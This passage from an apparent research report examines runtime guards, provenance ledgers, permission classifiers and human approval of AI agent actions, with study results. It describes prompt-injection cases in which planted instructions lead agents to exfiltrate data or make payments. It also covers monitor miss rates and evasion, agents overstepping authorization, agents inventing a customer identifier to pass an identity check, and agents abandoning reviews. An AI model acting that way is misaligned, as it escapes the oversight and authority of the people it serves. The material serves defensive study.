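Permitted steps can also lower a count before it is checked. Kurady and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an insurer whose policy sends any application with three or more material problems to a more senior person. Software finds four problems in an application. One component then resolves a problem by correcting an address, another removes an apparent duplicate, and a third classifies a discrepancy as too small to matter. The final check counts one problem and lets the application through without senior review, although each component did only what it was allowed to do. The paper reports no experiments. A rule that the count may only rise would prevent this, but it would also keep real duplicates in the count. Kurady and colleagues instead propose recounting from the original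 documents. If a language model does the recount, though, it may make the same judgments as the components it is checking.

Some violations don't appear in any single run. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the meeting is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so either offer is harmless by itself. But if the assistant's choice depends on the interview, its offers reveal something about why the user is busy.

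Schneider's limit applies here because no single run satisfies or violates the policy by itself. Each run complies on its own, so a guard that never raises a false alarm has to allow every run and so catches no violations. Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge 30 test cases one action at a time. Eight models blocked nothing, and the ninth blocked three cases, only slightly more than the one harmless case it blocked. When the same models received both runs together, eight of the nine flagged all 30.

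A team can look for leaks by comparing runs in an offline audit, or prevent them by withholding the reasons for busy slots from the step that writes the offer. Withholding the reasons is safer, but the assistant then can't use them when writing the offer. An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no such leak in 80 trials, so it isn't clear that current agents often have the problem.

### What the Cumulative Consent Ledger tracks

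Many harms can't be detected from a simple total, but a guard can detect them from the history of one run without comparing whole runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the file name is unremarkable.

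Their Cumulative Consent Ledger records each tool call with its actual values and effects, and never relies on the agent's description of what it did. From these records it builds a family tree of the data: which file came from which, where copies went and who gained access. A new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it, even if the agent copied nothing from some of the inputs. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the combined effect, compares it with the user's original restriction and returns one of three verdicts:

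- **Allowed:** the effect doesn't break the restriction.
- **Violation:** it does.
- **Unknown:** the record is too incomplete to decide.

Knowing that a file came from the raw rows wouldn't be enough, since a legitimate file of totals comes from them too. The monitor also has to check how the agent made the file.

### The ledger as an execution gate

As a gate, the ledger blocks both violations and unknowns without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested it on 24 pairs of tasks, each with a malicious and a harmless version, involving email, cloud documents and purchasing. Two agents built on small models ran every version five times with the gate and five times without it, for 960 runs:

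| Model | Gate | Malicious runs with a forbidden effect | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented almost nine in ten forbidden effects but also blocked four harmless runs per agent. The tasks were scripted, and the test assumed a complete and trustworthy record, so results in a real company would probably be worse.

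In a separate test of 120 violations and 120 harmless actions, the monitor flagged 107 of the violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the full monitor caught 69, but it caught 48 without the links between files and only 16 without any record of accumulated state. With part of the event record missing, it caught 51, and because the gate blocks unknowns, agents then completed only 76.7% of harmless runs. An attack strategy designed in advance to evade the monitor reduced the number caught to 60, and attackers who could keep adjusting their strategy might evade it more often.

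The monitor also raised five false alerts on the 120 harmless actions and returned "unknown" for two. Half the actions in the test were violations. If only one in 1,000 were, then at the same rates the monitor would block about 62 harmless actions for each violation it stopped.

### The ledger as a review screen

The same records can help a human decide. The review screen quotes the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact file, tool and recipient. Above the buttons, one statement describes the combined effect: the attachment comes from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events that support this statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to judge whether it is one.

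Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them malicious, which gave 960 decisions:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s |
| Description with the exact values of the call | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s |
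| The same, plus the restriction and a log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s |

The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them tests only how the facts are arranged. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the arrangement may have made no difference. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and call the analysis exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance.

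The evidence is stronger that reviewers need the history in some form. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with the short description to 32.5% with the log. People using the ledger still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they did no better than people using the log, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 for each. The study didn't test what happens when the ledger's statement is wrong, and a mistake stated confidently could mislead a careful reviewer. Reviewers who rarely see a violation may also tire of approving requests, which the next section covers.

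### Identical actions with different reasons

History can matter even when the harm lies in a single action. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $490 because the user asked it to. In another run, the user didn't ask, but the agent makes the same payment because of an instruction planted in an email. The tool calls are identical, so a rule based on the type of action must either block the payment the user wanted or allow the one they didn't request.Knowing the recipient and amount doesn't help, because those are also the same.

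*Same Action, Different Justification*, which the machine learning conference ICML lists for 2026, tests this with pairs of identical irreversible actions, such as payments, code deployments and database changes. Only one action in each pair traces back to a genuine request from the user. It compares five defenses on five families of pairs, and its abstract reports these scores:

| Defense | Families of pairs it separated |
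|---|---|
| Keyword filters | None |
| A language model that judges the input and the action | Two of five |
| Causal-Chain Authorization | Five of five |

The language model succeeded only where the user's intent was visible in its input. It failed, mostly by allowing actions it should have blocked, when it had to judge whether a verifiable chain of records led from the user to the action. Three stronger models also failed at this, and at judging whether an agent had stayed within its delegated authority. A better model therefore doesn't seem to make up for the missing information.

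The paper's own method, Causal-Chain Authorization, is path-based, meaning that it judges an action by the route that led to it. It checks trusted records of where a request came from, what authority the user delegated and whether the audit trail covers every step. It also checks that the action matches the request. The median check took 0.1 milliseconds. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because only this method among the defenses in the table received the records that distinguish the pairs. *Same Action, Different Justification* acknowledges that a valid chain doesn't guarantee valid content. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay an invoice after an attacker has changed the amount on it.

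Language models can judge permission better when they receive the evidence for it, but they can still misread that evidence. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept each operation fixed and changed only the proof of permission, such as whether a delegation was active or revoked. Two of the eight guards tested, built on Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 cases correctly. A guard designed to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. On a set of 1,215 requests under public access-control policies, however, GPT-OSS Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 lawful requests.

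### The price of judging history

A limit on single payments needs only the call itself. A running total needs one stored number for each supplier, which must be kept when the agent restarts. The ledger needs a record of every event and of what each file was derived from. Kurady and colleagues expect storage and delay to grow with the length of the run and the number of quantities to check. Delay may not be a serious problem, since the ledger's monitor took a median of 24 milliseconds per check. A permission ratchet needs far less history than the ledger but blocks more harmless work.

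Relying on records of origin is the more serious weakness. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calls trustworthy records of this kind a prerequisite for any rule that depends on history. If the agent copies invoice rows with a script that the recorder doesn't cover, the new file has no recorded link to them. Kurady and colleagues add that if a program deletes evidence it classifies as irrelevant, no later check can recover that evidence. The team therefore has to keep the original data and mark items as discarded instead of deleting them.

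Rules about history are also harder to read than a rule like "no payment above $500", which anyone can understand. The language that Sankar and colleagues use for their guard adds the operators PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE to refer to the past. With SINCE, a team could write a rule that is still readable, such as allowing a payment only if the supplier's bank details have stayed the same since a human confirmed them. *Sapien* (2026) describes whole sequences of tool calls with regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns, plus variables that carry values from one call to the next. The manager responsible for payments probably couldn't tell whether such a pattern allows a tenth payment of $490.

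In *AESP*, an agent may have several policies, and the system approves a payment if any one of them permits it. A payment that an older policy permits therefore still goes through after someone adds a stricter policy, even though they might think they have tightened the limits.

Many developers need rules about order anyway. *FAVA* (2026) examined public software projects with instruction files for coding agents and found that 90% had such rules, such as running the tests before saving a change. These rules are easy to read, but they are only instructions to the model.

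An enforced rule is easier to check when it comes with short example histories, each with the expected verdict. For the supplier payments, these could include two payments of $490 that go through, a third that the guard holds, and a payment to the same supplier under another name. The manager can read the examples instead of the pattern, and a program can rerun them whenever someone changes the rule.

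## How well humans make the decisions reserved for them

Reserving a decision for a human protects the work only if that person exercises judgment. In a short test where half the requests were unsafe, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones even with the consent ledger. A developer supervising a coding agent may answer a hundred approval prompts in a day and rarely see a dangerous one. This can lead to approval fatigue, in which people keep approving requests but stop reading them.

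### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tests how well users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, make approval decisions. It compares manual approval with "auto mode". With manual approval, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command. In auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier decides instead. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and blocks calls that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for.

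Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The classifier judged the same commands:

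| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

(The 137 and the 110 follow from Anthropic's figures by subtraction.)

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier blocked would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who received only the doubtful commands might do better, but the study didn't test that.

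Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but that can't be the main problem, because five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have found the command hard to interpret, or been in the habit of clicking "allow" from their everyday work.

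The testers may also have had little reason to care, because they weren't working on their own projects. People might look harder at a command that could delete a month of their own work. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result to justify making auto mode the default. It doesn't report false-alarm rates for the testers or the classifier, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The classifier probably doesn't refuse everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees.

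The study's most important limit is that it concerns frequent command prompts, so the 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how well people make final decisions. A person who marks the export ticket "done" makes one decision at the end of the work and can try the button first.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the study, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't make people behave safely, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. Many developers had already stopped answering prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. By November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according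 to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales. The first was the severity of any harm, where 0 was a reversible change to a scratch file, 7 was deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. The second was how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

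Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is better evidence than the tester study in one respect, because the sessions came from real users working on real projects.

But the safety system flagged these sessions because something in them looked suspicious. The percentages therefore don't show how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use, and they may not show which mode is safer. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 60 in each contained serious harm. If the system flagged all 60 harmful manual sessions and 890 harmless ones, the share of flagged manual sessions with serious harm would be 60 out of 950, or 6.3%. If it flagged all 60 harmful auto sessions and 2,440 harmless ones, perhaps because blocked calls look suspicious, the share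 would be 60 out of 2,500, or 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes.

Auto mode was also optional at the time, so people working on live systems, where an accident can reach severity 7, may have chosen to approve each step themselves. A fair comparison would assign the modes at random and count harm across all sessions.

### Commands and plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of command prompts but 39% of plans. (Its earlier article put the rejection rate for prompts at 7%.) This difference matters for one-way rules because a reserved decision, like a plan, comes up rarely, covers a whole piece of work and is written for a person to read.

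Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. That is plausible, but a rejection rate measures how often people disagree, not how well they spot mistakes. If only one command in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer rejects 1%. The tester study is stronger evidence of inattention because the right answer was known.

The gap could also arise because a command is one step, while a plan contains many choices, and a user may reject the whole plan over any one of them. If users objected to each choice in a plan as often as they object to a command, about 3% of the time, they would reject a plan with 16 choices 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39% of the time, without paying more attention to any single choice.

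Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than refusing a command, because work has not started yet, and "no, use the existing library instead" is a normal way to edit a plan. Users have usually just typed the request when the plan appears, whereas commands arrive while they are doing something else. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful to begin with, or have harder tasks.

These explanations could all be true, and Anthropic's figures can't distinguish between them. A better test would plant a known fault in some plans, as the vendor did with commands, and count how many reviewers find it.

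### Whether fewer decisions get more scrutiny

Approval fatigue may not be the whole problem. An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people decide better with fewer prompts. In it, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks the user had set and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount.

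In the first group, people had to approve each action themselves. In the second, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the person. Members of the third group first set their own rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Extra actions blocked | Prompts for extra actions that people approved |
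|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The groups with fewer prompts didn't block more actions. In the second group, the model passed all seven extra actions to the person, as it should have, and people approved almost half of them. In the third group, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the extra actions. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already removed anything serious, although Yan's data can't confirm this.

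An extra action isn't necessarily harmful, and some participants may have welcomed it. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The session also took about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens after a long day of prompts. Yan recruited some of the third group later than the others, so comparisons with that group aren't fully randomized.

Still, people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the extra ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they weren't refusing at random. That block rate is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, though the samples and sets of actions differ too much for a direct comparison. One likely reason for the gap is that anyone can understand "read your private messages", whereas a dangerous shell command can look much like a safe one. If so, a team that cuts the number of prompts also has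 to make the remaining ones easier to understand.

### The same classifier on ambiguous requests

An independent test of auto mode had a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine technical work, such as canceling old computing jobs or deleting stored files. They made many of the requests deliberately vague and decided in advance which items the user had authorized the agent to touch. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other jobs had similar names.

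The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81.0% (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). Auto mode sends only some kinds of action to the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier evaluated, it allowed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authorization and blocked 31.9% of those that did not. Agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks.

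This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 89%, because the two studies measured different things:

| | Anthropic's tester study | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier had to recognize | A clearly dangerous command | An ordinary command aimed at the wrong item |
| Result | Blocked 89% | Missed 81%, so blocked 19% |
| Human result on the same actions | Blocked 13.6% | Not tested |
| Version | Published in August 2026, model behind the classifier not named | April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent |

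A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous whatever the user asked for, but a command that cancels one job looks routine and is wrong only if the job belongs to a colleague. To catch that mistake, the classifier would have to know who owns the job. But it doesn't receive the results of the agent's earlier tool calls, which Anthropic removes to keep planted instructions away from it.

In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with this 17% either, because they deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized items side by side.

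The 81% may be out of date. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more information about the code it was protecting, and its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%. That improvement may not carry over to vague requests. Ji and colleagues also ran each request only once and used a language model to grade the actions, though a human who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44.

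Nobody knows how humans would have done on these requests. A stranger to the project might have approved just as many wrong cancellations, but the person who wrote the request would at least know which job they meant. That is a good reason to keep some decisions for the user, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How developers describe their own decisions

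Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but, after many similar requests, "stopped caring". Another said they read nothing when a delivery was due in three hours.

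These answers are self-reported, and respondents probably overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the behavior of Anthropic's testers. The answers are more useful for showing when people are more or less careful. About three quarters say they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected. Familiarity, a large number of requests and a protected test environment make them less careful.

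*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a team can't assume that a colleague who carefully reviews an agent's code also carefully reviews the commands it runs.

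Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types. These are associations in a sample of volunteers, so they don't show that awareness makes anyone careless, but they suggest that training people about incidents won't fix the problem by itself.

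Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line records of changes, were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Careful people may be more likely to inspect diffs, or diffs may give developers something concrete to judge.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues judged a request by what could go wrong, whether they could undo it, and whether it fitted the task. A bare command answers none of these questions directly. A request to mark the export ticket "done" could answer them like this:

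| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Original task | The export button produces an empty file |
| Effect of approval | Ticket 214 moves to "done", its parent ticket closes, and the customer receives an email |
| Undoing it | A person can reopen both tickets but can't take back the email |
| Evidence | The changed lines of code, the latest test run, and an exported file to open |
| Not checked | Exports with more than 1,000 customers |

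The harness should fill in the effects and the evidence from its own records. The exported file matters most because it lets the reviewer test the result instead of judging a description of it. The last row shows a reviewer with only five minutes where to look.

More information isn't always better. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The full log should therefore be available, but behind a link. More than half wanted a lasting record like this, mainly to look things up afterwards.

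The reviewer also needs to be able to do more than approve or refuse an action. When a person refuses, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task, and one interviewee couldn't tell whether the alternative respected the limit they had set. The screen should let the reviewer specify that limit, for example by choosing between "don't use this file" and "don't do anything that needs this password". For the export ticket, "send back" should come with a field for what is wrong, or the agent may return the same fix with a new note.

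Some requests shouldn't reach the reviewer. In the same survey, 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. If a team would always refuse a permission, it can remove that permission from the agent's credential so that reviewers don't have to keep refusing it. Routine approvals are harder to automate. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

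A team can measure its reviewers the way Anthropic's vendor did. The team could tell reviewers that some tickets will be tests, then occasionally send them one with a fault that a careful person would find, such as an export that leaves out the last customer. A safeguard would keep the faulty code from reaching customers if a reviewer approved it. If reviewers caught only 3 of 20 such tickets, the rule that a human must mark the ticket "done" would give the team little protection, even if the software enforced it reliably.

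## What one-way rules cost in useful work

Even when reviewers decide well, the rules that send work to them cost time. A team that limits the export ticket's agent can lose useful work in four ways:

- A finished fix waits until a person has time for it.
- The guard refuses an action that would have done no harm.
- The agent notices an error in its own work but may not reverse the move it has made.
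- A refusal or an unanswered request stops a piece of work halfway.

A team should measure the time an agent spends waiting for review separately from the work it can't do because it lacks access, since the two problems need different remedies. Adding a reviewer shortens the wait but doesn't help an agent that can't reach a file it needs.

### Refused actions and abandoned work

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks, first with full rights over the machine and then under enforced restrictions modeled on those that companies commonly use. In the strictest setting, an agent had no administrator rights, could write to only a few folders and could reach only listed websites. Every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

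Seven of the tasks required something the restrictions forbade. On the other 82, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, nearly all the added cost came from workarounds, such as rebuilding blocked software from its source code.

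Most of the loss came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the restrictions. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be noise. A team can therefore predict much of the loss by running a known solution to a typical task under the restrictions before deploying an agent.

These were fixed limits on a machine, not human approvals, and the agents learned about them only from ordinary error messages. Explaining refusals may help. The guard that Sankar and colleagues built did so, and it lowered task completion by less than two points. Davidovich and colleagues work for Accomplish AI, which funded their study.

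A classifier also blocks some harmless actions, and a stricter one blocks more. In Anthropic's test on real tool calls, the first stage of its classifier blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower second stage rechecked the blocked calls and reduced the figure to 0.4%. The agent usually needs only one retry after a wrongly blocked call, because it looks for another way to continue.

However, after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to step in, or ends the run if there is no user interface. At a false refusal rate of 8.5%, an agent that does nothing wrong would reach 20 refusals after about 235 calls, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. The rate of false refusals therefore limits how long an agent can work unattended.

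A security system's strictest setting can block legitimate work. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security system for agents that blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions at its maximum setting and none at its default. A classifier trained on the text of planted instructions caused 14 of the 18 blocks by misjudging ordinary requests to write files or send email. The test was small, and the system's developers ran it themselves.

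Refusals don't always lead to safe results either. Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested two small open models on customer service tasks. Their guard blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. Some agents got past an identity check by making up a customer's identifier. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates the certainty of this finding as very low because nobody has independently replicated it. Agents in the study by Sankar and colleagues completed most of their tasks, so the low rate of safe completion may reflect weak models more than guards in general.

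Work can also stop after a human reviews it. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents often "ghost" reviewers, or stop responding, when a pull request needs repeated revision. This wastes the reviewer's time. A long wait for review probably makes ghosting more likely, since the run that produced the code may have ended days before the comments arrive.

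### How the review queue grows

Suppose a company's agents open 40 pull requests a day and its reviewers clear 25. The backlog grows by 15 a day, so after ten days it is 150 and a new request waits six days for review. After another ten days, the backlog is 300 and the wait is 12 days, even though the reviewers are working at the same pace. An extra day of reviewing at the weekend clears 25 requests, which is less than two days' growth.

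The review queue gets worse when an agent isn't allowed to reverse its own errors. If the agent finds a fault in its fix after sending the ticket to review, it can add a note, but the ticket keeps its place in the queue. If 4 of the 25 daily reviews go to work in which an agent has already found a fault, the team loses 16% of its review capacity.

Waits can be long even when the reviewers keep up on average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to the review of AI output:

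average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per review

Here ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use, and c² measures how much review times vary. The formula treats the team as one reviewer and assumes that requests arrive at random. Suppose c² is 1, meaning the standard deviation of review times equals their average. With 20 requests a day and capacity for 25, ρ is 0.8 and the average wait is 0.16 of a working day. With 20% more requests, or 24 a day, ρ is 0.96 and the average wait is 0.96 of a day, six times as long. Once ρ reaches 1, the wait grows without limit, as in the example with 40 requests.

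### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers opened 2.09 times as many pull requests each. Not all of that increase came from AI. The paper's main estimate of AI's effect, which compares developers with their own earlier output and adjusts for company-wide changes, is 1.46 times as many.

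The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company did not develop the backlog in the example, though for a while it seemed to be heading that way. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of its pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to completion, but this figure then fell. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the same figure rose from 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. So careful review stayed slower than before, and the company kept up by letting more changes bypass it. In the example, letting 15 of the 40 daily requests skip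 human review would also stop the queue from growing.

A team that reserves approval for humans can't use that solution. Either work will wait in a queue, or reviewers will approve more of it without reading closely. At this company, the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled for the median reviewer, while the number of reviews with comments stayed flat. An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, but it satisfies the rule whether or not the reviewer read the work carefully.

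He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the missing reviews wouldn't have caught many obvious faults. But the data didn't include outages, security problems or code that is hard to maintain, which are among the main reasons to require human review.

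Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations on GitHub and found that humans reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

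AI-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion.

### What fewer interruptions are worth

Approval prompts cause a different delay, because they stop the agent mid-task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who must approve every command can't start a large task and walk away. Auto mode is meant to remove this delay.

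Anthropic claims that users at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The company's article *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. For OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often when a separate agent reviews risky actions. All three figures come from the companies that make the products.

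Selection could explain much of the 25%. Auto mode was optional when Anthropic published the figure, so the people using it may already have been more productive, or had more work that suited an agent. He et al. found that early adopters of AI tools were opening far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they adopted the tools.

The nine-fold figure measures interruptions, and how much extra work the agent gets done depends on how quickly the user answers. Suppose an agent stops every five minutes and the user answers in 20 seconds. Stopping every 45 minutes instead lets the agent do only about 6% more work. If the user takes an hour to answer each time, the same change lets it do more than five times as much. Fewer interruptions therefore mainly help people who leave agents running rather than watch them.

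More finished code also means more to review. If auto mode did raise output by 25%, the agents in the earlier example would open 50 pull requests a day instead of 40. After ten days, the backlog would be 250 instead of 150, and a new pull request would wait ten days for review.

Some users switch back to manual approval when the stakes are high. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each call by hand when he works on live systems, and one at the robotics company Nuro who reads the agent's code reviews before his colleagues receive them. This fits the warning in OpenAI's *Auto-review* that its reviewing agent can make mistakes and is not a deterministic guarantee of security.

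### When a review is worth its cost

A simple test can help a team decide which decisions to reserve. A review pays for itself if

p × L × d > cost of the review

where p is the chance that the action contains a harmful error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and d is the share of such errors that the review catches.

Suppose p is 0.1% and L is $200,000, so the expected loss without a review is $200. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers on dangerous commands, a review saves $27 on average. At 89%, the classifier's rate on the same commands, it saves $178. Both rates come from command prompts, so they are only examples of a poor check and a good one. A review that costs $50 is worth it only in the second case, and it breaks even at a detection rate of 25%. Below that rate, the team should improve the review or drop it, because adding reviews of the same quality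 would lose more money.

The cost has to include the wait. If each day of delay costs $20, a six-day queue raises the total from $50 to $170, and even the good check is barely worth it. A 12-day queue raises the total to $290, and the check is no longer worth it.

Bartolucci and Vivo derive a similar rule, in which a reviewer checks an output only if its perceived risk exceeds

cost of reviewer time / (effectiveness of review × loss)

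In their model, each minute a reviewer spends on one item delays all the others in the queue, so a longer queue makes each check cause more total delay. Reviewers under pressure therefore check less, even if they are perfectly rational. In one of their examples, risky outputs become more common, the queue grows, and the perceived risk at which reviewers check an item rises from 11% to 33%. This result comes from mathematics rather than observation of real reviewers, but it suggests that a team should set its reviewing standards before a busy period starts.

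Reversibility reduces the loss, L. If a 48-hour restore period cuts L from $200,000 to $2,000, even the good check is worth less than $2, and the team can let the agent proceed.

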